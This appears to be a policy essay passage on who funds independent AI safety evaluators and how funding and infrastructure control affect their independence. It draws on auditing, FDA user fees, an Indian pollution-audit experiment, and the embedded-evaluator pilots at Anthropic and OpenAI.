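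Developers can promise not to pay for particular results. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the company's approach to outside testing. According to a summary by the marketing firm Stan Ventures, OpenAI gives assessors money or subsidised computing and never ties payment to whether the results are positive. This protects the current payment, but the evaluator still has to consider whether it will get the next contract.

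Random rechecks could discourage false alarms, but only if the penalty is large. If the funder has a second team repeat one evaluation in ten, the penalty for an unjustified alarm would have to exceed £1.05 million to outweigh a gain of £105,000 from raising it. Few evaluators could pay that, and an evaluator can defend a borderline judgement even when the second team disagrees.

The funder can more easily reduce what the evaluator gains from a later step. It could cover the evaluator's general costs with a fixed annual sum, so that payment for a later step covers only the work required. It could also give that step to a different organisation, although the new team would need time to learn the model and arrange access. To make punishment harder, the funder could promise to cover general costs for six months after it stops ordering work, so that the evaluator could risk writing an unwelcome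 report, knowing it would have time to find other income.

### Who else could pay?

It seems fair that developers, and not taxpayers, should pay for safety testing, because developers create the risk. They can pay for an evaluation without choosing the evaluator. People who defend payment by developers usually say that only developers have the money and the access, but an evaluator can get access without taking a company's money. METR, for example, relies on donations, although AI companies have given it access and free tokens.

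| Who pays | What the payer wants | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | To release the model, and to find faults before the public does | It can hire a more agreeable evaluator next time |
| Government | To protect the public, and often to help its own industry | Budgets and priorities change with politics |
| Philanthropists | To reduce risks they care about | They can lose interest, and some may hold shares in AI companies |
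| Insurers | To avoid paying claims | They care about insured losses and may simply exclude the largest risks |
| Customers | A product that is safe for their own use | Each would rather let another customer pay |
| Industry, through a levy | To keep the levy low | Companies may try to control the body that spends it |

Insurers have the most direct financial interest in accurate evaluations, because a missed danger could cost them money. But an insurer can lose no more than it has promised to pay, and a catastrophe could do far more damage than that. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly whether insurers may exclude AI risks, and to require explicit cover when buying from frontier developers. They also suggest writing audits into government purchasing rules. This would partly solve the problem with customers, because a government is a large enough customer to insist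 on a test that smaller ones could never afford.

Financial auditing shows what can happen when companies pay their own examiners. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for other services to it. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding its debts. Congress responded in 2002 by limiting the other services auditors could sell to audit clients and by creating a board to inspect auditors, funded mostly by fees on listed companies. Credit rating agencies kept a similar conflict of interest. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid them to rate mortgage investments and could switch to a more generous agency.

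Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. They also propose standard terms that stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor, mandatory disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people moving between companies and auditors. These measures would expose and reduce the conflict of interest, but the developer would still pay the auditor. Brundage and colleagues therefore call for urgent work on other ways to fund audits.

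Pollution control provides the best evidence that changing who pays evaluators helps. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports an experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants normally hired and paid their own environmental auditors. For about half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other teams recheck some of their readings. In the second year, they also paid auditors for accuracy. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants polluted less.

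The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the effect came from the central pool alone. A second team can also re-measure a chimney's emissions more easily than it can determine whether a model would help a novice build a weapon. Still, the auditors in both groups came from the same profession and inspected the same kinds of plant, and changing who hired, paid and checked them was enough to make their reports much more honest.

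### A levy of 0.01%

An AI levy could raise useful sums at a very low rate. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion that year, mostly because of AI. A 0.01% levy on that investment would raise about $72 million. That is seven times what Congress gives CAISI in a year and not far below the $84 million that IFP estimates for a fully equipped CAISI. A company investing $200 billion would pay $20 million.

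Unlike a flat public budget, the pool would grow with the industry. The same four companies invested about $410 billion in 2025, so the levy would have raised $41 million that year. But if investment fell back to the 2025 level, the pool would lose 43% of its income, while the models already built would be no less dangerous. The body running the pool would therefore need to save in good years.

The tax base is also a poor match for the risk. It leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, although some of the four companies' data centres run those developers' models. It also includes warehouses and other investment that has little to do with AI. Legislators could instead tax training compute or AI revenue, which would fall more directly on frontier developers but give them a reason to argue about definitions. Avoiding the levy would hardly be worth the legal fees at a rate of 0.01%, but it would be at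 1%.

A voluntary pool would not require a law, but any company could leave after a bad report. If four companies contributed equally to a $72 million pool, it would lose $18 million when one left. Neutral management matters as much as stable funding. The AI Safety Fund is one such pool, but an industry body runs it. A more independent pool would give companies no vote on which evaluator gets which model, and might assign evaluators at random from an approved list.

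### What happened when drug companies paid their regulator

Drug companies have helped pay for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) since Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act in 1992. A company pays when it applies for approval of a new drug, and the fee for a full application is now more than $4 million. The FDA charges the same fee whether it approves or rejects the drug, so it earns nothing extra by approving it.

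The law also limits Congress's ability to replace public money with fees. The FDA must refund the fees unless Congress gives it at least as much for salaries and expenses as in 1997, adjusted for inflation and not counting the fees. The agency must also keep spending at least as much public money on drug reviews as it did in 1997, again after adjustment. Public funding has met these minimums, but fees have grown so much that they now pay for most of the reviewing.

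If Congress charged developers for CAISI's tests, it could add a similar rule with CAISI's current $10 million as the floor. If Congress then cut CAISI's public budget to $5 million, CAISI would also lose the fees. The rule would discourage cuts, but it could leave CAISI with very little money if Congress cut the budget anyway.

There is some evidence that the fees affected the FDA's decisions, mainly through deadlines. Congress has to renew the fee programme every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates performance goals with industry, including how quickly it will review applications. Congress's auditors reported in 2002 that the median approval time for standard drugs had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 in 2001. Patients got useful drugs sooner, but the share of new drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons rose from about 3.1% in the eight years before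 the fee law to about 3.5% in the eight years after. Withdrawals are rare, so that difference could easily be chance.

In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found that drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the data. If the finding is right, the rush to meet deadlines made mistakes more likely, even without the industry buying any particular approval.

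AI evaluators already have about a week to test some models, so a fee system could do more harm by letting developers negotiate the length of an evaluation than by letting them negotiate its price. Legislators could set a minimum testing period in law and let developers negotiate only administrative matters.

### Who controls the computers?

An evaluator with neutral funding can still depend on the developer for everything else. Adan and colleagues distinguish two kinds of authority over an evaluation. Design authority means deciding what to test, how to test it and how to score the results. Infrastructure authority means controlling the computing, data, funding and model access the test needs.

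They applied this distinction to twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025:

| Arrangement | Projects | What African participants controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Extractive collaboration | 4 | Little or nothing; they mostly supplied data, language skills or some of the tasks |
| Dependent innovation | 5 | The design, but not the resources to run or continue the work |
| Constrained independence | 3 | The design and at least some of the resources |

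Only two projects reached a high level of independence. Sunbird AI, in Uganda, used powerful graphics processors paid for by a foundation grant, and its main study needed only about 20 hours of processor time. SAfriSenti, a South African project, relied on university hardware, some rented computing and volunteers. No project that controlled only design had more than partial independence. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this result follows partly from their definitions, because they count being able to run and repeat a test as part of independence.

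The source of the computing mattered as well as the amount. Adan and colleagues consider an evaluator to have control of a philanthropic grant for as long as it lasts, but only partial control of free credits from a technology company, since the company can withdraw them. Masakhane, an African research community, used free OpenAI credits to test models, including OpenAI's own. Another project combined credits from five short-term sources. More hardware would not always have helped. A Spanish-led study of foetal ultrasound scans from African hospitals ran on one consumer graphics card, but the African participants had no role in its design or analysis.

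Government institutes divide authority in a similar way. In three joint tests by the international network of AI safety institutes, the institutes that led each test also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya first marked and analysed answers in Kiswahili. In a later test it wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing, but the lead institute ran them and scored them with its own tools. The automated scoring was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the people best able to notice its errors had little control over it.

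National income doesn't fully explain this division, because Canada also has no documented role in running models in any of the three tests. The records don't show whether Canada or Kenya wanted a larger role. Kenya's part in the design did grow.

The most important finding for staged funding is that all twelve projects depended on resources with an end date. None documented a permanent team with its own computing and a mandate lasting several years. A funder that pays for only one step at a time would put evaluators in the same position. It could avoid this by paying for a core team between alarms and giving evaluators cash for computing that they can spend with any supplier.

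Technical methods may also reduce the developer's control over an evaluation. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which Google can't see an evaluator's test prompts, though the evaluator still needs Google's permission to run them.

### Anthropic pays one evaluator and not another

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed independent evaluators inside the company, with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then made the same commitment.

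Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, though Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. The two companies already had a joint business group, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (Tom's Guide). A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

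That arrangement is in tension with Anthropic's own *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published a month later, which says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Accenture is large enough to survive losing the evaluation contract, but a critical report could also damage a much bigger business relationship, the same problem Arthur Andersen had as Enron's auditor.

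Anthropic's agreement with METR is much stronger. Six METR employees have company equipment, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but can't veto METR's findings. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers.

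These terms improved during negotiations. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. But Anthropic hasn't given every evaluator the same freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological part of a risk report, still needs the company's approval to publish.

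Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks, but admits that the parallel is imperfect. The biggest difference is that Anthropic chooses its evaluators and could decline to invite them back. The US agency that supervises national banks decides which examiners to send, even though it gets most of its money from fees on those banks.

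### OpenAI's pilots

OpenAI took two months to announce its first four embedded assessors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a week after Altman's promise, OpenAI had published principles for outside assessors, which include giving the company time to fix problems before publication.

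In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the non-profit research group Transluce says it will take no payment for its six-week pilot, though OpenAI will cover computing, equipment and office space. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI granted or refused.

Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. However, it will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and can take disputes there. This is a useful safeguard, but the public will have to trust the committee to act on findings that only the committee can read. In Adan and colleagues' terms, Transluce has some design authority and almost no infrastructure authority. Refusing OpenAI's money has made it less dependent on the company for funding, but not in other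 respects.

Apollo Research, which tests whether models secretly work against their developers, has six people at OpenAI for four months. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo calls the right to explain its limits publicly essential. It will need that right because, according to a rule the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

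The assessors also have less access than an employee would. OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo can speak to, and none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages, according to researchers quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports OpenAI's acknowledgment, in a footnote, that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

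Employees may also be reluctant to talk. In October OpenAI fired three people who worked on safety, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believe they were fired over how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, colleagues who saw the dismissals will probably be more careful about what they tell evaluators.

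Goodfire studies the internal workings of models and, unlike the other three, produces findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. thezvi cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire apparently turned this down, which suggests it values its independence. But an evaluator that might one day sell itself to the company it examines has a much larger financial interest than any fee would create.

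OpenAI has still given outside evaluators more freedom to publish than it did in the summer. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve METR's post. Apollo's terms, by contrast, don't let OpenAI remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

### The auditor in the White House accord

On 29 September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on AI safety. One of its commitments is to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and CNBC reports that it left open how to fund these evaluators, how much access they would get and whom they would report to.

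In practice, each company can decide what counts as keeping its promise. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says its four pilots support its commitments under the accord. But thezvi points out that none of the four checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies, as an auditor normally would. A pilot can produce valuable research on a model without auditing the company.

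From January 2028, Illinois's SB 315 will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries, according to MINT Research. This will give auditors steady work that developers can't withhold altogether, but a developer that commissions its own audit can still look for a lenient firm. Illinois could reduce that risk before 2028 by approving a list of auditors, assigning them at random and paying them from a standard fee charged to each developer.
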